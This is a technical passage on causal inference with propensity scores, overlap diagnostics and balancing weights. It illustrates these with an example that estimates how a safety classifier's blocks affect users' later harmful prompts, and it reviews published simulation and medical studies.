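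An embedding can also contain too much information. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, showed that an analyst may discard any information in the text that doesn't predict both treatment and outcome. They simulated acceptance decisions for 11,778 computer-science papers, with a true treatment effect of 0.06 on the probability of acceptance. The unadjusted estimate was 0.14, and adjusting for an off-the-shelf embedding from BERT, an early language model, gave −0.25. Training the embedding to predict treatment and outcome brought the estimate to 0.07.

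Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, measured the loss of overlap in a study of intravenous fluids for patients with sepsis. With 42 structured variables, 8.18% of patients had estimated propensity scores outside the range 0.03 to 0.97. Adding the physicians' notes raised this to 20.44%. Their remedy keeps only a small set of words, chosen so that the remaining unexplained variation in the treatment is unrelated to that in the outcome. It reduced the share of scores outside that range to zero.

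That zero is hard to interpret, because discarding real confounders would also improve overlap. Zhang and Cai's test can reveal that the selected words are insufficient, but it can't prove that they suffice. Their simulation is better evidence because the true propensity scores were known. In the simulation, word selection cut the share of extreme scores from about 30% to 11%. The 95% confidence intervals from inverse probability weights contained the true effect 76% of the time, compared with 36% and 49% for two earlier methods. Some of the apparent lack of overlap in text therefore comes from overfitting, which careful estimation can reduce.

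### When the text reveals the treatment

Some studies ask how an attribute of a text affects its readers, for example whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply. The text completely determines the treatment, so there is no overlap after conditioning on the whole text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call this lack of overlap "apparent" because treated and untreated texts may still overlap well in the confounding part of the text, such as its topic.

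One remedy is to train a language model to predict two numbers from each text: the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it. The analyst then estimates the propensity score from these two predictions alone, which leaves out any information that predicts only the treatment. The effect estimate combines this score with the outcome predictions.

Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, comparing five-star reviews with one- and two-star reviews. They simulated the outcome, with a true effect of either 0 or 1, and used product type as the confounder. The average absolute bias of their estimates ranged from 0.002 to 0.114 over eight settings, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 when using the outcome predictions alone. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, compared with 0% to 2% for the outcome predictions alone. This coverage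 is still too low to treat them as true 95% intervals.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, argue that representations of the full text can still encode the treatment. Before training the representation, they mask the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated" in a study of sentiment. In 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5, 99.98% of documents had propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 when the representations used the full text. Masking reduced this to 1.7%, and the bias of inverse probability weighting fell from 0.090 to 0.009. They also tried erasing everything in the representation that linearly predicted treatment. Overlap became almost perfect, but the bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment, because the erasure had removed the confounders too.

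They then simulated outcomes for about 13,500 real Amazon reviews. Masking kept a median of 87% to 98% of propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 2% to 6% for their implementation of Gui and Veitch's method. With a binary outcome and strong confounding, masking reduced the bias from 0.235 to 0.100, so the adjustment was still incomplete despite good overlap.

With a refusal classifier, the treatment is a response to the text rather than an attribute of it, so these remedies only partly apply. Masking suits a study of the provider's own wording, such as whether a curt refusal drives away more users than an explanation. It can't correct the comparison between blocked and unblocked prompts, because the words that trigger a block also indicate what the user wants, and masking them would remove the confounder from the features. An embedding of the whole conversation would include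 the refusal message, but embedding only the text before the flag avoids this.

Summarising the text by predicted outcomes is more promising when the classifier responds to features of the text that don't affect the outcome, such as an unusual format. Imai and Nakamura simulated an extreme case, in which a fixed rule assigned treatment using 16 of 4,096 features and none of those 16 affected the outcome. Their method also learns a summary from the outcome. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect in 96.5% of runs, but its average error was 1.7 for a true effect of 1. A larger neural network retained more information about treatment and had an average error of 3.3. Adjusting for all 4,096 features gave an average error of 4.4.

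Riskiness, by contrast, is a confounder. Under a fixed threshold, the model of outcomes without a block has to extrapolate to the riskiest prompts. It may predict the same outcome for an extreme prompt and a borderline one, which would make them look comparable, but nothing in the logs supports that prediction.

### Checks to run before weighting

The analyst should fit the propensity model on one part of the logs and compute the scores on another. Otherwise, a flexible model can memorise who was treated, and its scores can show a separation between treated and untreated users that isn't real.

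The **standardised difference** for a feature is the difference in means between the groups divided by the standard deviation among the treated. Features with large values need the most correction from weighting. Small values are only weak evidence of overlap, because each one compares just the means of a single feature. If every treated user sent 50 messages last month, while half the controls sent none and half sent 100, the difference in means is zero but no control is comparable to any treated user. Small differences across many features can also add up, as in the table above.

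Histograms of the propensity scores for treated and control cases, plotted on the same axis, show ranges that contain treated cases but hardly any controls. Counts are better than percentages, which can make three controls look like a large group. A log-odds scale also helps, because scores of 0.99 and 0.999 look alike on an ordinary axis but imply very different weights. A crude propensity model, or one that lacks an important confounder, can still produce histograms that overlap well.

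An **AUC** near 1 can be a sign of poor overlap, but it can also occur when every treated case has comparable controls. Suppose there are 1,000 treated cases and 10,000 controls, of which 9,000 are ordinary prompts that no classifier would block and 1,000 are indistinguishable from the treated cases. The AUC is 0.95, even though every treated case has a propensity score of 0.5 and many comparable controls. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't rule out poor overlap either. If a tenth of the treated cases have no comparable controls and treatment was random for everyone else, the AUC is only 0.55.

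A high AUC may also reflect features irrelevant to the outcome, such as the rollout bucket. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers*, an applied medical study, calls the AUC uninformative for judging a propensity model, whose purpose is to balance features. A high AUC is more useful as a reason to investigate, which the analyst can do by removing a suspect group of features and refitting both the propensity model and a model of the controls' outcomes. If the AUC falls sharply and the outcome predictions are no worse on new data, those features were probably not confounders. If the predictions get worse, the lack of overlap is real and the features should stay.

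The **share of treated cases with e(x) above 0.9** measures the overlap problem for the ATT more directly than the AUC does, because it ignores ordinary traffic. Above 0.9 there is less than one control for every nine treated cases, so each control needs a large weight. But the share depends on how many controls the analyst kept. If the analyst discards nine in ten controls at random to save computing time, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.91 although the users are no different. The share also reflects only the ratio of controls to treated cases, and the number of controls matters too: 5,000 controls for 100,000 treated cases may be enough, but five for 100 are not. Cases above 0.9 are often the conversations the provider cares about most, so a sample of them is worth reading.

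To check overlap, the analyst can measure the distance from each treated case to the nearest control and compare it with the distance to the nearest case in a random sample of other treated cases. The sample should be the same size as the control group. If the controls are much farther away, they come from a different population. The analyst should also count how many different controls appear as nearest matches, since one unusual user may be the nearest match for hundreds of treated cases. Distances are only as meaningful as the features used to compute them. For example, two prompts about the same chemical may be close in an embedding even though the users who wrote them want different things. Having someone read 50 of the matched pairs is a quick way to check for this.

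With many features, nearly every case is far from every other, so this last check can fail even when weighting would work. A related test is whether each treated case lies in the convex hull of the controls, which is the set of points that weighted averages of the controls can reach. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) notes that this test is also hard to pass with a moderate or large number of features. Balancing weights only have to match the average of the treated group, which is a weaker requirement than matching every member.

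## Computing the two kinds of weight

How well balancing weights work depends on which averages the analyst matches. In a small invented example, a provider gives each user a risk score x of 0, 1, 2 or 3, based on what they wrote before the flag. It has blocked 100 users and has 1,000 unblocked ones for comparison.

| Risk score x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 800 | 150 | 49 | 1 |
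| Treated | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Share treated, e(x) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Inverse probability weight of each control | 0.0125 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 10 |

The outcome is 1 if human raters find another harmful prompt from the user within a week, and 0 if they don't. Without a block, the chance of a 1 is 0.1 × x², which is 0%, 10%, 40% and 90% at scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean of Y(0) over the blocked users is 0.29. The analyst doesn't know these chances and has to estimate that mean from the controls. If the outcome is 1 for 20% of the blocked users, the true ATT is −9 percentage points.

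### From a propensity score to a weight

The formula for the ATT weight follows from Bayes' theorem, as Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, show. Let f(x) be the share of all cases with features x. Among the treated, the share with features x is proportional to f(x)e(x), and among the controls it is proportional to f(x)(1 − e(x)). To turn the controls' mix into the treated group's mix, the analyst multiplies by the ratio of the two. The f(x) cancels and leaves

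w(x) = e(x)/(1 − e(x)),

which is the odds of treatment. Each treated case keeps a weight of 1. For the ATE, the same argument gives controls a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)) and treated cases a weight of 1/e(x).

The table shows how quickly the odds grow, and how much an error of 0.01 in the score changes them.

| e(x) | Weight | Weight if the score is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10.1 |
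| 0.98 | 49 | 99 |

With a single four-valued feature, the analyst can estimate e(x) from the observed shares, and the weight at each score is the number of treated users divided by the number of controls. The estimate of the mean Y(0) is the weighted sum of the controls' outcomes divided by the sum of the weights. This division makes the weights average to one, which, as Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, is necessary for the estimate to rise by exactly t when every outcome rises by t.

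These weights sum to 100, so the lone control at x = 3 carries 10% of the total. The effective sample size measures what that concentration costs:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

With equal weights, the ESS would equal the number of controls, 1,000. Here it is 100²/143.4, or about 70. The lone control accounts for 100 of the 143.4 in the denominator.

### Why a likelihood fit can leave features unbalanced

With hundreds of features, most combinations occur only once, so the analyst needs a model of the propensity score. The usual choice is logistic regression, which assumes that the log of the odds is a weighted sum of the features. Maximum likelihood then picks the coefficients that make the observed pattern of treatment most probable. Sverdrup and Hastie (2026), in *balnet*, a paper on software for balancing weights, write out the equations that this fit solves. For each feature,

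Σ over all cases of (Z − ê(x)) × x = 0,

where ê is the estimated score. The fit therefore matches predicted treatment to observed treatment. Balance for the ATT is a different condition:

Σ over controls of [ê(x)/(1 − ê(x))] × x = Σ over treated of x.

Nothing in the likelihood equations guarantees this, even when the logistic model is correct.

The likelihood fit does balance something. Rearranging its equations gives

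Σ over treated of (1 − ê(x)) × x = Σ over controls of ê(x) × x.

These are the overlap weights, which give the most weight to cases that were about as likely to receive the measure as not. Li and colleagues proved that overlap weights from a logistic fit balance the features exactly. *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions* (Zhao, 2016) concludes from this that the ordinary likelihood suits the average effect in the overlap group, not the ATT or the ATE.

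In the example, a logistic model of treatment on x, fitted by likelihood, gives weighted controls an average risk score of 1.53, against 1.50 among the treated. This gap is small but grows as overlap worsens. The standard remedy is to check the balance, add squares or interactions to the model and refit, but this isn't guaranteed to balance the features. Zhao tried it for the ATE on 200 simulated cases, adding terms one at a time, and the likelihood fit never brought all eight features within a standardised difference of 0.1.

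Zhao's alternative keeps the logistic model but fits it with a different loss. Under the likelihood, a control with score e adds −log(1 − e) to the loss. Zhao's loss for the ATT replaces this with 1/(1 − e), and for a treated case it uses −log(e/(1 − e)). Raising a control's score from 0.5 to 0.98 increases its contribution from 0.7 to 3.9 under the likelihood loss, and from 2 to 50 under Zhao's. A control with a very high score therefore adds an amount close to the weight it would receive. At the minimum of Zhao's loss the features balance exactly, so the weights from this propensity model are also balancing weights.

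### The balancing problem

The more direct route skips the propensity score and searches for the weights themselves. First the analyst lists the balance functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, a term from Josey, Juarez-Colunga and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Covariate Balance using Bregman Distances*. These may be features, squares, products or any other functions of x. The computer then solves

minimise Σₖ (Σᵢ wᵢφₖ(xᵢ) − φ̄ₖ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

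subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1,

where i runs over the controls and φ̄ₖ is the average of φₖ among the treated. The first term is the total squared imbalance. The second penalises large weights. Because the weights sum to one, Σw² equals 1/ESS, so the penalty is a direct charge for losing effective sample size.

The number λ controls how strongly uneven weights are penalised. If it is very large, every control gets the same weight, which gives the raw comparison. If it is close to zero, the solution balances the functions as well as the data allow, even if this lowers the ESS. A feature measured in thousands of characters would dominate a yes/no feature in the sum, so analysts normally standardise the balance functions first.

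The two constraints make the estimate a true average of observed outcomes, so for a yes/no outcome it can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. With negative weights, the estimate could extrapolate beyond the controls and leave that range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest setting λ to roughly the variance of the outcome among cases with the same features. The weights then minimise the worst possible mean squared error, provided the outcome depends on the balance functions through coefficients whose squares sum to at most 1. Thelen, Miano and Keele (2025), in *A primer on using balancing weights to estimate inverse probability weights*, estimated this variance by regressing the outcome on the features among the controls and taking the variance of the residuals, which was 0.07 in their data. They studied kidney injury in 5,431 hospital patients and balanced 33 features to estimate an ATE. Balancing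 weights removed 99.99% of the average imbalance, compared with 81% for weights from a logistic regression fitted once. Balancing weights also gave a slightly higher ESS, at 5,020 against 4,992.

Apart from that one variance, the calculation doesn't use outcomes. The analyst can fix the weights before looking at any result and reuse them for a second outcome, such as whether the user cancels a subscription. Zubizarreta (2015), in *Stable Weights that Balance Covariates for Estimation With Incomplete Outcome Data*, lists this reuse as one advantage of weighting in general.

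### Entropy balancing and stable balancing weights

The best-known balancing methods turn the imbalance term into a constraint. They choose the most even weights that make the balance functions match, exactly or within a stated tolerance. They differ in how they measure evenness.

Entropy balancing, which the political scientist Jens Hainmueller proposed, minimises Σ w log w and requires an exact match. Stable balancing weights, from Zubizarreta's paper, minimise the variance of the weights and allow each function a tolerance δₖ:

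minimise Σᵢ wᵢ² subject to |Σᵢ wᵢφₖ(xᵢ) − φ̄ₖ| ≤ δₖ for every k, wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

Since Σw² is 1/ESS, the weights that minimise it have the highest ESS of any non-negative weights with the same balance. Greifer (2025), in *Using optweight to Estimate Stable Balancing Weights*, compared the two measures on a teaching dataset about a job-training programme, with 185 treated people and 429 controls. Under exact balance, the ESS was 108.6 with squared weights and 98.5 with entropy. The largest weight was 6.0 times the average with squared weights and 9.4 times with entropy.

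The table shows the methods applied to the risk-score example. The last column gives the average of each estimate of the mean Y(0) over repeated draws of the outcomes.

| Weights on the controls | Weight on the control at x = 3 | Mean of x | Mean of x² | ESS | Estimated mean Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| IPW, observed shares | 10% | 1.50 | 2.90 | 70 | 0.290 |
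| IPW, logistic model in x fitted by likelihood | 7.9% | 1.53 | 3.07 | 80 | 0.307 |
| Entropy balancing on x | 7.5% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 86 | 0.300 |
| Stable weights on x | 1.6% | 1.50 | 2.53 | 154 | 0.253 |
| Stable weights on x and x² | 3.3% | 1.50 | 2.90 | 114 | 0.290 |
| Target (the treated) | | 1.50 | 2.90 | | 0.290 |

Matching only the mean of x raises the ESS to 154, from 70 with IPW from the observed shares. But it estimates that the rate of blocked users sending another harmful prompt would have been 0.253 without blocking, when the true value is 0.29. The rate with blocking is 20%, so the analyst would report that blocking lowered it by 5.3 percentage points when it lowered it by 9. The weights match the treated users' average risk score mostly by using controls at x = 1 and x = 2, and they give no weight to the 800 controls at x = 0. This leaves the weighted controls' scores less spread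 out than the treated users' scores, which makes the estimate too low because the outcome rises with the square of the score.

Adding x² to the balance functions corrects the estimate and lowers the ESS to 114. Adding x³ as well would leave only one possible set of weights, because the shares of the four scores would have to meet four conditions (matching three averages and summing to one). The shares would be 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, the same as with IPW from the observed shares, and the ESS would be 70.

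Balancing weights have a higher ESS here because they balance fewer functions of x, which is safe only if those functions capture how the outcome depends on x. An analyst who reports the ESS of 154 as an advantage over IPW is therefore implicitly claiming that the rate of harmful prompts rises linearly with the risk score.

### The propensity model inside the weights

Balancing weights appear to avoid modelling who gets treated, but there is a propensity model inside them. For entropy balancing, a short calculation with Lagrange multipliers reveals it. Attach a multiplier θₖ to each balance condition, and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. The result is

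wᵢ ∝ exp(θ₁φ₁(xᵢ) + θ₂φ₂(xᵢ) + ...).

Under a logistic propensity model, the odds e(x)/(1 − e(x)) have exactly this form. Zhao and Percival (2017), in *Entropy Balancing is Doubly Robust*, use the match to show that entropy balancing fits a logistic regression by a different criterion. In place of thousands of weights, the computer can search for one coefficient per balance function, by minimising

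log Σ over controls of exp(θ·φ(xᵢ)) − θ·φ̄.

In optimisation, this is called the dual problem. In the example, the likelihood fit gives a slope of 1.99 for the log-odds on x, and entropy balancing gives 1.95, the slope at which the weighted controls average exactly 1.50 on x.

Stable weights correspond to a different model, in which the odds of treatment are a linear function of the balance functions, cut off at zero. With x alone balanced, the implied odds rise in equal steps, and each control at x = 1, 2 and 3 in the example gets 0.3%, 1.0% and 1.6% of the total weight, respectively. The actual odds jump from 0.82 at x = 2 to 10 at x = 3. A straight line can't match that jump, so the lone control gets too little weight and the estimate misses the truth by more than entropy balancing does here. If x and x² were both balanced, both methods would give 0.29.

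A tolerance of δₖ adds a penalty of δₖ|θₖ| to the dual problem. Wang and Zubizarreta (2017) connect approximate balance to shrinkage, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero to prevent overfitting. If a balance function would be within its tolerance even without the constraint, its coefficient is zero and it drops out of the implied propensity model.

This makes the calculation practical for large logs. Sverdrup and Hastie balanced 553 features of 141,780 patches of conifer forest, 4,466 of which had burned at low intensity, to study later severe fires. Their program starts from a large tolerance and tightens it in 100 steps, which takes minutes on a laptop for a problem of about this size. At a maximum standardised difference of 0.05, only 65 features had non-zero coefficients. Before weighting, the largest standardised difference was about 470, for a measure of snow in September.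 A difference that large suggests the feature hardly varied among the treated patches, since the formula divides by their standard deviation. The same could happen in safety logs with a feature that nearly all flagged users share, so the analyst should look at the raw values before deciding that overlap is too poor to work with.

Because entropy balancing contains a propensity model and also matches the balance functions, it has two ways of being right. Zhao and Percival proved that, with no unmeasured confounding and with overlap, its estimate of the ATT approaches the truth as the data grow if at least one of these holds:

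- the log-odds of treatment are a linear function of the balance functions;
- the mean of Y(0) given x is a linear function of the balance functions.

The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is consistent if either the outcome model or the logistic propensity model is correct. If the mean of Y(0) is β₀ + β₁φ₁(x) + β₂φ₂(x), then any weights that match the averages of φ₁ and φ₂ also match the average of Y(0), whatever the propensity score looks like. If the logistic model is correct, the dual problem recovers its true coefficients. Zhao and Percival also showed that correcting the estimate with a linear regression on the same balance functions does not change it, because the correction multiplies the regression coefficients by imbalances that are already zero.

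Double robustness protects less than it may appear to in safety logs, because both halves use the same list of functions. An analyst who leaves out a square or an interaction that matters for both treatment and outcome loses both protections. With x alone in the example, neither condition holds, because the log-odds (−4.4, −1.3, −0.2 and 2.3) do not form a straight line and the outcome is quadratic. Entropy balancing would therefore converge on 0.300 however many users the provider added in the same proportions. This estimate is close to 0.290 only because the log-odds happen to be nearly straight.

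### Where the error comes from

The estimate can go wrong in several ways, and Ben-Michael and colleagues separate them with a decomposition that applies to any set of weights. They write it for the ATE; for the ATT the treated group takes the place of the whole sample. Let m(x) be the mean of Y(0) given x, and split it into a part that the balance functions can express, β·φ(x), and a remainder r(x). Then the error in the estimated mean of Y(0) for these treated users is

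β·(weighted control mean of φ − treated mean of φ)

\+ (weighted control mean of r − treated mean of r)

\+ Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the difference between a control's outcome and m(xᵢ). The first line is leftover imbalance, the second is the part of the outcome that the balance functions miss, and the third is noise. Only the first appears in a balance table.

The straight line that best fits 0.1 × x² among the treated is 0.3x − 0.16. When stable weights on x match its mean exactly, there is no leftover imbalance, so the whole bias of −0.037 comes from the part of 0.1 × x² that the line misses. If the weighted mean of x is instead allowed to be off by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.08, the ESS rises from 154 to 176 and the estimate falls to 0.228. The error is then −0.062, of which −0.024 comes from leftover imbalance and −0.038 from the part the line misses.

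Loosening the tolerance here raised the ESS only a little and, because x strongly predicts the outcome, added too much bias. The tradeoff is better for features that predict the outcome less strongly. In the job-training data, Greifer raised the tolerance from 0 to 0.02, and the ESS rose from 108.6 to 118.8. Raising it to 0.07 for race alone increased the ESS to 132.7. Whether that is wise depends on how strongly race predicts earnings, which can't be determined from the weights. For safety logs, an analyst who used controls from an earlier period to help choose the features can also use them to identify which features need tight tolerances.

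There is no reliable automatic rule for choosing the tolerance. Kaul and Kim (2025), in *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?*, explain why the usual way of tuning a model, testing it on held-out data, doesn't carry over easily: the held-out data also lack the average of Y(0) that has to be estimated. The usual tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations is a convention from the matching literature. A tolerance that is too tight can also leave no solution. Kaul and Kim cite a benchmark in which entropy balancing and stable weights failed for reasons of this kind on more than 40% of the datasets, though each had 4,802 people and only 58 features.

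The missed part of the outcome is harder to control because the balance table doesn't show it. With yes/no features, balancing every combination would in principle remove it, but twenty such features have more than a million combinations, too many to balance exactly. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest giving high-order interactions less weight in the imbalance term, on the assumption that they have smaller effects. For a refusal classifier, the interactions worth including are probably those between the type of request and the user's history, since users asking their first question about a pathogen may be very different from those asking their tenth.

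If outcomes are equally variable for every control, the variance of the noise term is that common variance divided by the ESS. With a yes/no outcome, variability depends on each user's chance of sending another harmful prompt, and a user with a 90% chance is more predictable than one with a 40% chance. Using the true chances in the example, the standard error of the noise is 4.2 percentage points for IPW from the observed shares, 3.5 for stable weights on x, and 4.3 for stable weights on x and x². The last is no more precise than IPW, despite an ESS of 114 against 70, because it moves weight from the control at x = 3 to the controls at x = 2, whose behaviour is the hardest to predict. The ESS is useful for detecting concentrated weights but is only a rough guide to the standard error.

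### When overlap gets worse

Suppose the classifier improves and the 100 blocked users are now riskier, with 0, 10, 30 and 60 of them at the four scores. The controls stay the same. The treated group's average risk score rises to 2.5, and its true mean Y(0) is 0.67.

IPW computed from the observed shares puts 60% of the weight on the one control at x = 3, and the ESS is 2.8. Whether that user sent another harmful prompt changes the estimate by 60 percentage points.

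Balancing weights barely help. All the other controls score 2 or less, so if the lone control at x = 3 has a share s of the weight, the weighted mean of x can be at most 2(1 − s) + 3s = 2 + s. To reach 2.5, s must be at least 50%. The best possible ESS is 3.9, with half the weight on the lone control and half spread evenly over the 49 controls at x = 2. This limit applies to all non-negative weights that match the mean, whichever optimiser is used.

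The logistic model fitted by likelihood fails to balance the risk score, the one feature in the model. Its weighted controls have an average risk score of 2.17, well short of 2.5, and its estimate of mean Y(0) is 0.51, where the truth is 0.67. This failure is also why its ESS is higher, at 11, with only 29% of the weight on the lone control. At x = 3, the fitted propensity score is 0.949, while the observed share of treated users is 60 out of 61, or 0.984. Predicting 57.9 treated users there instead of 60 lowers the likelihood only slightly, but it gives the lone control a weight of 19 when it should get 60.

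Li and colleagues recommend comparing predicted and observed rates of treatment within bands of the score, which catches large errors of this kind. This comparison isn't sensitive enough at the top of the range, where 0.949 and 0.984 look much alike. Comparing the weighted means of the features is a better check, and it reveals the problem immediately.

If the lone control disappears, no weighted average of the remaining controls can reach the treated average of 2.5, so no balancing weights give an exact match. Zhao and Percival state that, in general, entropy balancing has a solution only if no flat boundary in the space of balance functions separates the controls from the treated group's average. The likelihood fit needs only the weaker condition that no such boundary separates the controls from the treated cases themselves. Here blocked and unblocked users still share the scores 1 and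 2, so logistic regression would still return coefficients and weights, but the weighted controls could not average more than 2.

However, balancing weights can exist even when overlap fails. If we delete the control at x = 3 and keep the original treated group, with 10, 40, 40 and 10 users, then weights that put 20% on the controls at x = 0, 10% on those at x = 1 and 70% on those at x = 2 match the means of both x and x² exactly. The ESS is about 99 and the balance table is perfect, yet the ten treated users at x = 3 have no comparable control. The estimate of 0.29 is correct only because the outcome is quadratic in x. If the chance of another harmful prompt were 40% at x = 3, as it is at x = 2, the true value would be 0.24, but the weights would still give 0.29. The histograms and nearest-control distances from the previous section would show the gap.

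In the extreme case, all 100 treated users score 3 and no control does. As with a fixed blocking threshold, neither inverse probability weights from the observed shares nor exact balancing weights exist. The likelihood fit has no finite solution either, because a steeper slope always improves the fit. The penalised version of the balancing problem still returns weights, and the only sign that the comparison has failed is the remaining imbalance, which is at least one point because no control scores above 2.

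## How the two kinds of weight compare in published tests

In the risk-score example, the accuracy of each set of weights depended on the shape of the outcome, which an analyst doesn't know in advance. Simulations can show how often each method goes wrong, because the true effect is known. Ben-Michael and Keele ran the most direct test for the ATT under poor overlap, comparing balancing weights with IPW and overlap weights from a logistic regression. Their study appeared in *Epidemiology* in 2023, and the figures below come from the October 2022 version.

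### Three simulated designs

Ben-Michael and Keele simulated data using three methods from earlier papers. Each method varies overlap differently, so that the results would not depend on one definition of poor overlap. They ran each setting 1,000 times, with 1,000 cases per run. They measured bias and root mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation. Their balancing weights matched the averages of the features, and they set the penalty λ to prioritize balance over even weights.

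In the first design, a case receives the treatment if a weighted sum of six features plus random noise exceeds zero. The noise variance ranges from 20 to 100, and more noise improves overlap because treatment depends more on chance. By a rough calculation, about 1% of treated cases have e(x) above 0.9 in the noisiest setting and about 25% in the least noisy. The treatment raises everyone's outcome by 5. Balancing weights and overlap weights were unbiased at every noise level, with identical root mean squared errors. IPW had a large bias when overlap was poor, and its estimate was slightly too low even with the best overlap.

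In the second design, the propensity score follows a logistic model, and a multiplier γ between 2 and 6 scales its coefficients. At γ = 6, more than half of the treated cases have scores above 0.9. The methods ranked the same as in the first design, and IPW was biased unless overlap was high. This result is worse for IPW than the first because the logistic regression had exactly the right form here. The bias must have come from estimating such a steep model with only 1,000 cases.

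The third design has five independent features, and a case is treated if

(1.5X₁ + 1.5X₂ + 0.7X₁X₂)/c + U > 0,

where U is random noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Overlap improves as c rises from 1 to 10. The effect varies from case to case. In one version the variation has nothing to do with who gets treated, so the ATT equals the average effect in the overlap group (the ATO). In the other, the effect depends on X₁ and X₂, and the two averages differ.

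Balancing weights did well here at moderate and good overlap but were biased at the two poorest levels, c = 1 and c = 2.5. IPW was biased at every level. Overlap weights estimated the ATO well throughout, although in the second version the ATO is not the effect on the treated group.

### Why matching the averages was enough

In all three designs, Y(0) is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. In the third, the sum is X₂ + X₃. Matching the averages of the features is therefore enough to match the average of Y(0), so the bias of the balancing weights at c = 1 and c = 2.5 must come from leftover imbalance in the features, which an analyst would have seen in a balance table.

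The linear outcome helps overlap weights too. Li and colleagues proved that these weights balance the covariate means exactly when they come from a logistic model. With a linear outcome, that balance removes the confounding at any level of overlap, even when the logistic model is wrong.

The third design is described as having "poor overlap", but for some cases it has none. The noise always lies between -0.5 and 0.5, so every case whose weighted sum divided by c is above 0.5 gets the treatment. Its propensity score is exactly 1, as if a classifier had blocked it under a fixed rule. The middle column below follows from the formula.

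| c | Treated cases with e(x) = 1 | Balancing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 81% | biased |
| 2.5 | about 56% | biased |
| 5 | about 28% | good estimates |
| 7.5 | about 13% | good estimates |
| 10 | about 6% | good estimates |

At c = 5, more than a quarter of the treated cases have no comparable control, however much data the analyst collects. Balancing weights still recovered the ATT, but only because the same straight line describes the outcome both where there are controls and where there are none.

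For example, when c = 1, a case with X₁ = X₂ = 0.5 always gets the treatment, but cases with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = −1, or X₁ = −1 and X₂ = 2, sometimes go untreated and can serve as controls. The average of one control of each kind matches the treated case on both features, although neither control resembles it. If Y(0) depends only on X₂ and X₃, as in the simulation, the match on X₂ is good enough. If Y(0) also included the product X₁X₂, that product would be 0.25 for the treated case and −2 for each control. The estimate of the missing outcome would then be 2.25 too low, and the error would not show up in a table of feature averages.

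For a refusal classifier, X₁ might be how explicit a request is and X₂ how many earlier flags the user has. The weights would then use two requests, a very explicit one from a new user and a mild one from a user with many earlier flags, to stand in for a fairly explicit request from a user with some flags. This works if explicitness and earlier flags affect the outcome separately, but fails if having many flags matters mainly when the request is explicit.

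Ben-Michael and Keele acknowledge that they did not study how the choice of balance functions affects the results, and they cite other work in which adding squares and interactions helped. Their simulations are strong evidence that balancing weights match averages where IPW leaves large differences. The simulations provide little evidence about outcomes that depend on something outside the list of balance functions, which is the harder problem in safety logs.

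### The heart catheter patients

The medical application uses records of 5,735 critically ill patients at five American medical centres. Doctors gave 2,184 of them a right heart catheter, a monitoring device, within 24 hours of admission to intensive care. The outcome is death within 30 days. Statisticians have reanalysed these records many times because overlap is known to be poor.

| Weights | Estimated increase in deaths | Standard error | Imbalance removed |
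|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing weights (ATT) | 6.5 points | 1.6 | 100% |
| IPW (ATT) | 6.2 points | 2.1 | 81.3% |
| Overlap weights (ATO) | 6.7 points | 1.5 | 96.4% |

The last column averages the absolute standardised differences over all the features:

imbalance removed = 100% × (1 − average after weighting / average before weighting).

The formula in the paper leaves out the subtraction from 1, so it gives the share of imbalance that remains after weighting, not the share removed. Thelen and colleagues print the same formula in their primer, and an analyst who copies it into code will rank the methods in reverse order. The 96.4% for overlap weights is also odd, because they should exactly balance every feature in the logistic model. Perhaps the measure included features that the model did not.

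The three estimates differ by at most half a percentage point, much less than any of the standard errors. IPW left almost a fifth of the imbalance in place, yet its estimate was close to the other two. Either the unbalanced features did not predict death strongly, or the errors they caused cancelled out. Balancing weights gave a more precise estimate. IPW would need about 70% more patients to reduce its standard error from 2.1 to 1.6 points.

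Agreement between methods doesn't show that any of them is right. *So Many Choices* (Keele and Grieve, 2025) used the same patients to compare estimates from a wider range of methods with the result of a randomised trial of the catheter. Keele also co-wrote the earlier study, so this check is not fully independent. The outcome this time was death within six months, while the trial counted deaths before leaving hospital.

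| Method | Estimated increase in deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IPW | 6.1 points | 2.3 to 9.9 |
| Balancing weights | 6.2 points | 3.8 to 8.7 |
| Balancing weights, interactions added | 5.7 points | 2.7 to 8.8 |
| The same, plus a regression for the outcome | 1.7 points | −1.9 to 5.2 |
| Random forests for treatment and outcome | 2.6 points | −0.1 to 5.3 |
| Randomised trial | 2.7 points | −3.1 to 8.5 |

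Keele and Grieve conclude that balancing weights and IPW share a bias because both ignored interactions and curved relationships. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, finds these without the analyst having to specify them. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it, because the trial's interval contains every estimate in the table and its patients may have responded differently from those in the records.

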